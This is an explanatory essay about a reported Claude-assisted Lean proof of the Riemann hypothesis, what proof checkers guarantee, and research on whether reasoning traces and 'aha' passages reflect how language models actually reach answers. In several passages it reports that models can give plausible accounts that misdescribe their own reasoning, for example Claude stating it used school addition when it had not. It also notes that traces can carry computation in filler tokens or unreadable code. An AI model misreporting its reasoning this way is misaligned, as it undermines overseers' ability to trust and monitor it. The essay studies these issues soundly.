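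ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, then for x of at least 2,657 the error in the estimate is less than √x · ln x ÷ 8π, as Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976. For a million this gives a limit of about 550, and the actual error is about 129.

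Alpöge chose the general approach. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method counts certain points by building a polynomial that has a repeated root at each of them. The polynomial's degree limits how many roots it can have, which limits the number of points. The method uses derivatives to show that the roots repeat, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

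He has been frank about what he doesn't understand. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he has a limited command of some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. His description of Claude's part of the argument came from a machine-written summary, and he warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense" (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*).

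Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. He wrote in his note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he apologised and explained that the page count was a joke. He wrote that he had not felt comfortable attaching a machine-written exposition to this problem and did not think he could produce a readable one. Business Standard also quotes him on the code: "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave the page count as fact in December.

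The checks took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics, certified on 21 November that both the statement and the proof were correct. The organisations that support Lean and Mathlib endorsed the certificate, and dozens of people had compiled the code themselves. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a record of the tests, which unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) summarises. All 175,187 files passed, and the five main theorems used no axioms beyond Lean's usual three. They include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but do not cover every function for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

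The checkers' result does not depend on Alpöge's motives, which belong to the context of discovery. He announced the proof in the week of his employer's stock-market debut, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released a draft proof of about 900 pages, written without AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it, and Datta says that Masullo himself called it incomplete. Although people can read Masullo's proof, it is for now much less certain than the unreadable one Alpöge announced.

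### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewritten versions of the proof, one written to be readable, at about 300,000 lines, and one written to be short, at about 76,000. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes the work in detail. Volunteers had already tried deleting all the code that the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Sernau's team expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, with direction and advice from the researchers.

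The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, and the short version takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the short version on 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

Explanations are coming more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page account, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems, breaks the main argument into 15 steps but still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea as building objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 away from zero. Two other expositions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work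 on both, and by the end of November no independent mathematician had reviewed either in full.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the hypothesis. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has pointed out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". In early December the institute had not yet decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize.

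### What Lean guarantees

Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps, definitions and axioms by fixed rules. If the kernel works properly and the axioms are sound, an accepted theorem is true as written. But the written theorem may not be the one its author meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that such a mistake causes no visible failure and leaves a true theorem about something else.

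For example, someone might set ζ(s) = 1 for every s as a placeholder, intending to add the proper definition of the zeta function later. This function has no zeros, so it is true that all its zeros lie on Riemann's line. Lean would accept a very short proof that has nothing to do with primes.

A version of this problem has occurred in practice. In *MENTA v6*, González (2025) announced a full formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and said that Lean had verified it without "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Five minutes later another user, Michael Rothgang, replied with a line from the code whose Spanish comment, "Stub de la función zeta", marked a temporary stand-in for the zeta function. Searching a file for "sorry" won't find a stand-in within a definition.

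The placeholder itself is easier to catch. The American Institute of Mathematics has published a file of open problems that states the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and puts "by sorry" where the proof should be. Lean compiles such files with a warning, and it lists the placeholder as an extra axiom when a user checks what a theorem depends on.

People can also add axioms deliberately. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider class of functions. Root.cz reports that the code compiles but relies on three additional axioms, which are supposed to match theorems from the mathematical literature. Until someone confirms that they do, the Lean check shows only that the result follows if those three statements are true.

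Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in a much stronger position. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis before the proof existed, so nobody wrote the statement to suit the proof. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one there. Only someone who knows such conventions can judge whether the statement is right.

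The communities put this statement in a separate file that drew only on Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Understanding AI says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is true of the proof's steps, but the claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis also depends on people having read a short statement and its definitions correctly. Experts had examined these over a long period, and very little doubt remains. Before all the checks were complete, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was already 98 or 99% confident.

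### What mathematicians want from a proof

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that Maynard was "super excited" about the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying". He also pointed out that nobody yet fully understands it. William Thurston had described this reaction in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994). He thought the four-colour controversy came much more from mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, which the computer calculation didn't satisfy, than from doubts about the theorem. In his view, the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and theorems are one means of doing so.

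Lean doesn't check whether a proof serves this purpose. It returns the same result for a proof of 17 million lines as for one of 76,000, although Alpöge himself called the longer one garbage. If an insight is an idea that explains why something holds, a proof checker can't show whether a proof contains one. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng goes further than Thurston, comparing the AI proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering.

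Early in his career, Thurston solved so many problems about foliations, which divide spaces into layers, and did it so quickly that other people left the field. Advisers warned students not to enter it because he was leaving few problems to solve. He came to think that he had given people results without teaching them his way of thinking. AI could have the same effect on many fields at once.

Defenders of checked results can reply that knowing a theorem is true is useful even if nobody knows why. Many published theorems assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the hypothesis held. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, testing a number n requires repeating the basic calculation only for whole numbers up to 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that is at most about 106,000 short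 calculations. The new proof removes the assumption, and people can benefit from that without understanding theta lifts.

Checking a proof can also help people understand it. Sernau's team could attempt drastic simplifications because Lean would reject any change that broke the argument. Rubinstein knew that the 15 steps he was trying to explain belonged to a proof that works. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that an OpenAI model's earlier proof of a weaker statement mostly combined familiar ideas that people had not managed to put together. His first impression was that the proof of the full hypothesis works quite differently. If so, mathematicians may learn more from it.

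This reply is persuasive, but Lean has verified only the code, not the 1,687 pages of English explaining it. An AI system could write a fluent and plausible account that misdescribes why the proof works, just as Claude said it had used the school method of addition when it had used another. Mathematicians who read these texts for understanding will have to judge for themselves whether the explanations are right.

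Thurston's objection is about what mathematics is for, so people can accept it and still agree that a checked result is true. Thurston himself had no doubt that the four-colour theorem was true.

### Trusting the next answer

Mitchell's objection concerns trust, since a system that is right for the wrong reason may fail on the next problem.

In a well-known example from medical imaging, John Zech and colleagues trained networks in 2018 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. The networks could identify where an image came from almost perfectly, which helped them predict which patients had pneumonia. They often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that were not in their training data. Testing them only on more images from the original hospitals would have hidden the problem.

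AlphaFold may have a similar weakness. AlphaFold 3 also predicts where small molecules, such as drugs, attach to a protein. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill altered proteins' binding sites so that the molecules should no longer attach there. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems often put them in the same place anyway. The systems had apparently learned where such molecules usually go without fully learning the physics that holds them there.

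The objection has less force against a valid proof, because the proof's steps are sufficient reasons for its conclusion. A model may have chosen those steps by luck or habit, but the proof is valid either way. Users do not have to trust the model on the next theorem either, since Lean can check that proof too. More generally, users do not need to trust the system that produced an answer if they can check the answer easily and completely.

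Many useful answers have no such checker, so defenders of this view appeal to the system's track record instead. Doctors used general anaesthetics for over a century without knowing how they worked, because experience showed that they were effective. Regulators can approve a drug after successful trials even if nobody understands its mechanism. Defenders argue that it would be unreasonable to require more of an AI system.

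But a record supports trust only if it includes the failures. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026. This would suggest that its models usually succeed if they had attempted 800 problems, but usually fail if they had attempted 100,000. The 706 results could be equally sound in both cases, because failing to solve one problem doesn't weaken the proof of another. But someone deciding whether to believe the model's next unchecked answer needs to know how many problems were attempted.

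A drug trial is also most informative about patients like those who took part. For others, such as pregnant women or young children, doctors rely partly on knowing how the drug works. Similarly, a model's record in number theory is of little help to a government deciding whether to follow its advice on a new kind of financial crisis. No program can check the advice, and there may be no similar earlier cases. The outcome will come too late to help, and may not show whether the advice was good. Reichenbach's distinction is of little use here because it assumes people can assess an idea separately from its origin. Officials could examine the reasons in the model's trace, but could use them to decide how far to trust its judgement only if those reasons had actually produced the advice.

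## Whether "aha" passages in traces mark better reasoning

Officials who read a model's trace for its reasons would probably look hardest at the passages where the model seems to notice a mistake or have an insight. DeepSeek highlighted one such passage in its January 2025 paper on R1. It came from R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Partway through an algebra problem, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek took this as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach without being taught how.

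*Logic-RL* (2025) points out that "aha moment" can mean a sudden gain in ability during training, or just a model writing words like "aha" while it solves a problem. The researchers found no sudden gain in their own training run. Reflective words became steadily more common over 1,800 training steps, and the model was already doing some checking and exploring by step 10.

### Where "wait" comes from

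The phrases appeared before the training to which DeepSeek attributed them. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" in a test of 500 maths questions. Some of the ability behind the words may also predate that training. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that models still learning to predict text could sometimes correct faulty reasoning if the prompt ended with "Wait,".

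Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through the training of many openly available models. They found 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed almost absent. It usually came from training data that contained reasoning traces. Three of their models show the pattern:

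| Model | Training | Accuracy before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning, base without the word | 10.8%, 91.4% | 0, under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1's traces | 35.8%, 89.5% | under 0.01, 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning, base with the word | 52.3%, 84.9% | 5.07, 12.68 |

The first model's starting score is unusually low, partly because of the prompt format. Even so, a model can become much better at mathematics without learning to write "wait".

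A rise in reflective phrases alongside accuracy does not by itself show that the phrases mark better reasoning, because anything that becomes more frequent during successful training will rise with accuracy. *SRPO* (2025) describes reflective phrases becoming more frequent during reinforcement learning, and *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that they rose together with accuracy. In *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), which studies models that also read images, "aha" phrases were about twice as frequent in one trained model as in the model it came from, but the accuracy of answers containing them fell slightly, from about 20% to 19%.

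These results support the sceptics, but they don't show that "wait" is meaningless, since people also learn to say it from others. Kou and colleagues gave models the opening steps of a solution, with and without an added arithmetic error, and recorded how often the model soon wrote "wait" or a similar word. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3's use of these words became a better indicator of whether the steps contained an error, though it also used them more often overall, including when there was no error.

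### A strict definition of an "aha" moment

Counting words can't show whether a model's reasoning changed, or whether the change did any good. At Princeton, d’Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, therefore defined an "aha" moment by what happens to a model's accuracy. They saved copies of their models, called checkpoints, at regular points during training, and had each checkpoint attempt every problem several times, usually eight. For a given problem, let Pᵢ be the proportion of correct traces at checkpoint i, and let Sᵢ be the proportion that contain a reasoning shift. Checkpoint k has an "aha" moment on the problem if:

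1. earlier checkpoints nearly always failed: Pᵢ < δ₁ for every i < k
2. earlier checkpoints seldom changed strategy: Sᵢ < δ₂ for every i < k
3. traces with a shift now do better than traces in general: Pₖ(correct given a shift) − Pₖ(correct) > δ₃

The thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are for the researchers to choose. Suppose the first two are 2/8 and the third is 1/8, and that three checkpoints produce these invented results:

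| Checkpoint | Correct traces | Traces with a shift | Correct traces among those with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | none |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 |

Checkpoint 3 qualifies as an "aha" moment because the earlier checkpoints stayed below both limits and the gain is 2/2 − 4/8 = 0.5, well above 1/8. If one of the two traces with a shift had been wrong and there had still been four correct traces in total, the gain would have been 0 and the checkpoint would not have qualified.

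Such moments were rare. For the smallest model, between 0.45% and 2.80% of problem-and-checkpoint pairs qualified, depending on the first two thresholds, even though a gain of any size was enough.

Some of this rarity comes from the definition. If checkpoint 2 had solved the problem three times, checkpoint 3 could not have qualified, however good its change of strategy. The definition can also count flukes, because one lucky trace in eight can produce a large gain. In one of the paper's examples, only one of the eight traces was marked correct, and only that trace had a shift, so the gain was 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 percentage points. The question asked for a sum of absolute values, which is 27, but the answer printed with the trace is −1/27, so the automatic grader seems to have accepted a wrong answer.

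### Shifts and wrong answers

The study's broader comparison of traces with and without a shift is more informative. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro collected over a million traces on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each domain, and two larger models on mathematics only. They also tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training.

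To find the shifts, a program searched each trace for cues such as "wait", "actually" or "this fails because". GPT-4o then judged whether the text around the cue really revised the plan, for example by switching from completing the square to factoring. If it was unsure, the trace counted as having no shift. These are the results for mathematics:

| Model | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
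|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

Shifts did not become more frequent or more helpful as training went on. In crosswords, the small model's traces with a shift were right more often than those without (20% against 10%), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the clue.

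The headline comparison for the small model, 2.6% accuracy with a shift and 16.4% without, exaggerates the problem. More than four-fifths of those shifts occurred in Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without a shift.

Harder problems also cause more changes of strategy. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap for the small model in mathematics shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because there is more reason to change course in an attempt that has started badly. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would have to intervene in the trace and compare the model's answer with the one it would have given if it had carried on.

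D'Aliberti and Ribeiro call shifts "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". That seems right, though a shift could be a symptom of instability and still help correct it. Either way, for someone who only has the trace, a change of strategy in these models' maths solutions was a reason to trust the answer less. This supports Kambhampati's advice not to use traces to decide whether to believe an answer.

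### What the judge could miss

A model might change its approach without using a cue word, and this method would miss the change. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro checked 100 of the small model's traces that contained no cue words and found no shifts, which suggests that the method misses few shifts in that model's traces. Other models use different words. Kou and colleagues found that OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which was trained on reasoning traces, rarely writes "wait" but very often begins sentences with "but" or "perhaps". The Princeton study's rules don't count either word alone as a cue.

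The judge also received only the first 4,096 characters of a trace, and the instructions for mathematics limited the models to 750 tokens, far fewer than R1 normally writes. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved about 97% of MATH-500, but here it solved only about half, so the set-up probably lowered its score. With so few tokens, a model has little room to abandon one approach and complete another.

The passages counted as shifts in reasoning were sometimes unimpressive. One problem asked for pairs of numbers a and b, with a smaller than b, that had a given greatest common divisor and least common multiple. The model wrote that a and b were both 210, then that they couldn't be equal, floundered, and answered that there were infinitely many pairs. GPT-4o labelled this a shift in reasoning. On a test set of 20 traces, its labels matched the majority view of human annotators 90% of the time, but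 pairs of annotators agreed only about 70% of the time. Kou and colleagues warn that judgements by language models can even reverse the trends that human labels show.

No text-based method can detect a change in how a model represents a problem if the change doesn't appear in the text. Because of this limit, which D'Aliberti and Ribeiro acknowledge, their results do little to weaken the view that researchers should look for understanding inside the system. The results are also becoming dated. The strongest reasoning model they tested was R1, from January 2025, and GPT-4o, which they also tested, is not a reasoning model.

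### Asking for a second look

In mathematics, shifts did not reliably help the small model even when it was unsure, which is when an ability to reconsider might be most useful. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Shifts were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 23 percentage points in the more confident traces and 7 points in the most uncertain fifth. The 7-point drop was not statistically significant after adjustment, so shifts may have been harmless in those traces.

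Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. The researchers had the model attempt a problem, then added a sentence such as "Wait, we need to reconsider" and had it answer again. The small model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right, and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The gain was only half a percentage point in crosswords and almost zero in Rush Hour.

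In mathematics, the gain was about 15 points for the most uncertain fifth and 6 for the rest. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, because an unusually uncertain first attempt is likely to be worse than the model's average, so a second would tend to be better anyway.

The abstract's claim that prompting models in this way under high uncertainty "reliably improves accuracy" is too strong. In a smaller test on mathematics, the larger Qwen model gained 6 points, but Llama lost 4.

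These gains are evidence against the view that words like "wait" are pure decoration. They are weaker evidence against Kambhampati, who expects some added text to raise the chance of a correct answer whether or not it means anything to the model. Three differently worded requests gave similar results, so the exact words don't seem to matter. But all three asked the model to check or restart its work, so the results don't show whether a meaningless string would also help.

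### Models that say "wait" and models that don't

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing whole models. It paired each of four small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 with an ordinary model of similar size. The models attempted two kinds of puzzle at several levels of difficulty. In one, they had to work out which speakers always lie and which always tell the truth. In the other, they had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 2 × 26 + 38 = 90.

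Models trained to imitate R1 often began sentences with "Wait", "Hmm" or "Okay", while ordinary models tended to use words like "First" and "Determine". On harder puzzles, models more often mixed languages, repeated the same words, or looped until they reached their length limit, which Yang and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The researchers conclude that "aha" passages help a model avoid this and finish hard problems.

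A model that can change course may do better overall even if the traces in which it does so are less accurate, because those are the attempts that had already gone wrong. Similarly, a town is better off with a fire brigade, even though buildings with a fire engine outside are more likely to be badly damaged than other buildings.

However, the paired models differ in much more than their "aha" passages. Imitating R1 taught one model in each pair a whole way of working, and any part of that could have prevented the collapses. Yang and colleagues also think the R1-like models adjust their uncertainty to a problem's difficulty. But as difficulty increased, the models' uncertainty rose on the number puzzles and fell on the puzzles about liars, perhaps because the models kept repeating the given statements, which are easy to predict. These mixed results are weak evidence that the models were responding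 to difficulty itself.

### Picture puzzles and abandoned answers

The benchmark AhaPro, from November 2026, uses problems that are better suited to producing insight. In a rebus, the position and shape of words or pictures stand for part of a phrase. If the word STAND is printed above the letter I, the answer is "I understand". Someone who reads the two items in order is stuck until they see that the position stands for the word "under", which is close to what the Gestalt psychologists meant by restructuring. Guo and colleagues found 0.53 "aha" moments per rebus and only 0.03 per problem on MATH-500. So d'Aliberti and Ribeiro may have found few shifts in mathematics partly because those problems seldom require one.

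Guo and colleagues divide each trace into states, each made up of the current candidate answers, the evidence the model has used, and how well the two fit. They score each part from 0 to 1 and take the average. In the example above, a model that has noticed both items but not their position, and proposes a phrase that doesn't fit, might score (0 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.17. A model that gives "I understand" for the right reason scores 1. If it finds that answer and then goes back to the earlier one, the event counts as "missed".

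All eleven models were right more often at the end of a trace than at the beginning. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, the most accurate, improved from 50.0% to 58.4% on the traces where both answers were visible. It corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and changed 5.9% of its right ones to wrong ones. This is better evidence that revising can help than the Princeton comparison is, because comparing the start and end of the same trace controls for harder puzzles prompting more shifts.

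Nearly all of that model's corrections came with a substantive "aha" that improved its state, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the correctness of the answer makes up a third of the score. Changing a wrong answer to a right one will therefore usually count as an improvement.

Models also often failed to use the better states they reached, dropping between 7.7% and 60.2% of them depending on the model. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro had the highest rate, dropping 653 of 1,084. For supporters of the ability view, this is a good reason to credit a model with an insight only if it goes on to use the right idea, not just because the idea appears in its trace.

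A model's earlier reasoning can keep it on a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues took traces in which a model had noticed a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer, and deleted the reasoning that led up to it. Qwen 3.7 Plus then kept its wrong answer in 25% of 60 cases, compared with 57% when it could see its earlier reasoning. The model seems to have been stuck on its first reading of the puzzle, as people often are. But it found the right answer in only 18% of cases, up from 10%, so when it changed its answer, the new one was usually wrong too.

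Language models did much of the labelling in this study too. When checked against 62 revisions that people had confirmed, the full criteria scored 80% on a measure that penalises both missed events and false alarms, while cue words alone scored 65%. The eleven models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 but none from the GPT-6 or Claude 5 generations. For companies that publish only summaries of traces, the figures also depend on what the summaries leave out.

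### How often people's insights are right

People's feelings of insight are a better sign of a correct answer than the shifts in these traces. In 2016 Carola Salvi and colleagues reported four experiments, using word associations, anagrams, rebuses and degraded pictures. In each one, solutions that people said had come by insight were correct more often than those they worked out step by step. Salvi's team suggested that an insight tends to arrive complete or not at all, while someone working step by step can guess when time is running out.

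The strength of the feeling is also informative. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when people squeezed a hand grip at an "Aha!" moment, stronger squeezes tended to go with correct solutions.

Salvi's team asked how a finished solution had arrived, whereas d'Aliberti and Ribeiro looked at shifts in a trace, which are changes of plan along the way. People who change their plan halfway through a problem may also be wrong more often than those who don't need to. A deeper difference is that a person's feeling of insight arises with the solution, and they can report it even if they have never read about such a feeling. A model's "aha" may be only imitation, so the usefulness of people's reports is little reason to trust it.

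Even people can be led to feel insight about a wrong answer. Hilary Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) had people study lists of related words and then solve anagrams whose letters almost spelled another word connected with the list. People often gave that wrong word and felt an "Aha!", though a weaker one than for correct solutions.

Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) showed 300 people statements with one word scrambled. People who unscrambled the word rated the statement as more likely to be true, especially if they had felt an "Aha!" This happened with false statements too. The feeling came from solving the anagram, which had nothing to do with whether the statement was true. A difficult trace could affect its readers in the same way if the satisfaction of finally following a step makes the claims around it seem more credible.

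## Whether the content of a trace produces the answer

A reader who finds a striking sentence in a trace, followed by a correct answer, will usually assume that the sentence led to the answer. That assumption bundles three claims:

- The tokens matter. Without some text before the answer, the model would do worse.
- Their meaning matters. If the text meant something else, the model would answer differently.
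- The trace gives the model's actual reasons. Whatever it presents as the grounds for the answer really led the model there.

Each claim needs its own experiment. Suppose a model writes "7 × 86 = 602, 40 × 86 = 3,440" and then gives 4,042 as the product of 47 and 86. To test the first claim, researchers can delete the working and check whether the model still answers correctly. To test the second, they can change part of the working, such as 602 to 612. If the model then answers 4,052, it was using the meaning of what it had written. To test the third, they need a cause they already know about, so they might add "the answer is 4,042" under the question. If the model gets the answer right only when that line is there, the line influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the trace mentions it.

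### Dots in place of working

Deleting a trace removes both the words and the space they take up. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, separated the two by replacing the words with dots. They trained small networks on a puzzle called 3SUM, where the task is to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits in each position add up to a number ending in zero. The last three items in the list 01, 10, 73, 27 qualify, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. On lists of twelve three-digit items, networks that had to answer immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing. Networks with a row of dots before the answer were right every time, after a fifth as much training.

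The dots help because a network computes something at every position in the text, whatever the token is. It can add the first item to the second at one dot, the first to the third at the next, and so on, then check whether another item completes any of these sums. To test whether the network was using the dots for something like this, the researchers froze all of a trained network except its last attention layer (which gathers information from earlier positions), retrained that layer, and gave the network fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number.

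The networks needed special training to use the dots. Half of their examples had dots, and the other half had the sums of pairs written out, with no sum depending on another. Networks trained on dots alone got about 71% on lists of fourteen, no better than networks that answered at once. In another version, each step in the written examples depended on the one before, as it usually does when people work through a problem. The networks then failed to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Large models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, also gained nothing from dots.

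Some newer models do answer more accurately when given filler text, though nobody trained them to. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer. Its accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%, and on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2 improved too. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones.

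Brauer and her colleagues could also see much of what the models were computing. On questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first number was clearest in the activations at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared just before the answer when the model got it right, but was missing when the model got it wrong, even though both numbers were usually still there. On the Mozart type of question, the team copied the activations at 100 dots from one question into another, and in 13% of cases the model then gave the answer to the first question. So the activations at the dots affected the answer, although the dots themselves were identical.

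When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, however, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. The written steps therefore tracked the computation on these easy problems. The results with dots show only that the text doesn't have to track the computation, and that better accuracy isn't enough by itself to show that the meaning of the words helped.

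### What one pass cannot compute

Dots let a network do more operations in parallel but not more in sequence, because each pass goes through a fixed number of layers. To do more steps in sequence, the network has to write a result down and read it back in at the first layer. A dot can't carry a result, because it is the same dot whatever the network has computed. Pfau and colleagues summarise theoretical work showing that a long enough trace lets a network solve kinds of problems that it couldn't solve with any reasonable number of dots.

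He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turned this into a limit on any transformer, the usual model design, regardless of how it was trained. One of their tasks amounts to following cups on a table. Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them in one of 60 permitted ways. The final order is easy to find by writing down the new order after every instruction, but someone who has to answer at a glance can only guess once the list is long enough, and will be right about once in 60 attempts.

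They call the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach the task's ceiling, c. Let s be a model's accuracy with its trace, and e its accuracy after researchers replace the trace with something that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a repeat of the question. Making the replacement and then answering takes only a fixed number of passes, so

e ≤ c, and therefore s − e ≥ s − c.

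For the cups, c is about 1/60 on long lists, so nearly all the accuracy of a model that always answers correctly comes from the trace. This value of c relies on a conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. As predicted, small networks trained on the task solved lists of every length tested when they had their traces, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the traces.

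This is the best argument that traces are more than decoration. It shows that on such a task the tokens must depend on the problem and on one another, but not that they must mean what an English reader takes them to mean. He and colleagues point out that their proofs don't require a readable trace. A model could therefore track the cups in a code that English readers can't understand.

Their tests on ordinary mathematics are harder to interpret. On MATH-500 and a set of harder competition problems, erasing the trace lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the tokens was just as harmful, but shuffling whole sentences did no harm. If the model needed to follow the argument, shuffling the sentences should have lowered accuracy too, because it puts the steps out of order. The likely explanation is that a finished trace nearly always contains the answer, and the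 model can find it whatever order the sentences are in. When the researchers kept only the opening part of a trace, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. So erasing a finished trace partly tests whether the model can still read off the answer, and gives little information about which sentences produced it.

### Mazes with the wrong traces

Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of a trace matters by changing the traces that networks learned from. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. Each example consisted of a maze, a trace of the A* algorithm searching it, and the correct path. Since A* follows exact rules, a program could check every line of a trace. For a second set of networks, the researchers kept the mazes and paths but shuffled the traces, so that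 each maze came with the trace from a different maze.

The table shows how many new mazes, of the same kind as those in training, each network solved. One of the combinations has no comparable figure.

| Training mazes | Trained without traces | Trained with correct traces | Trained with traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Walls placed at random | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |

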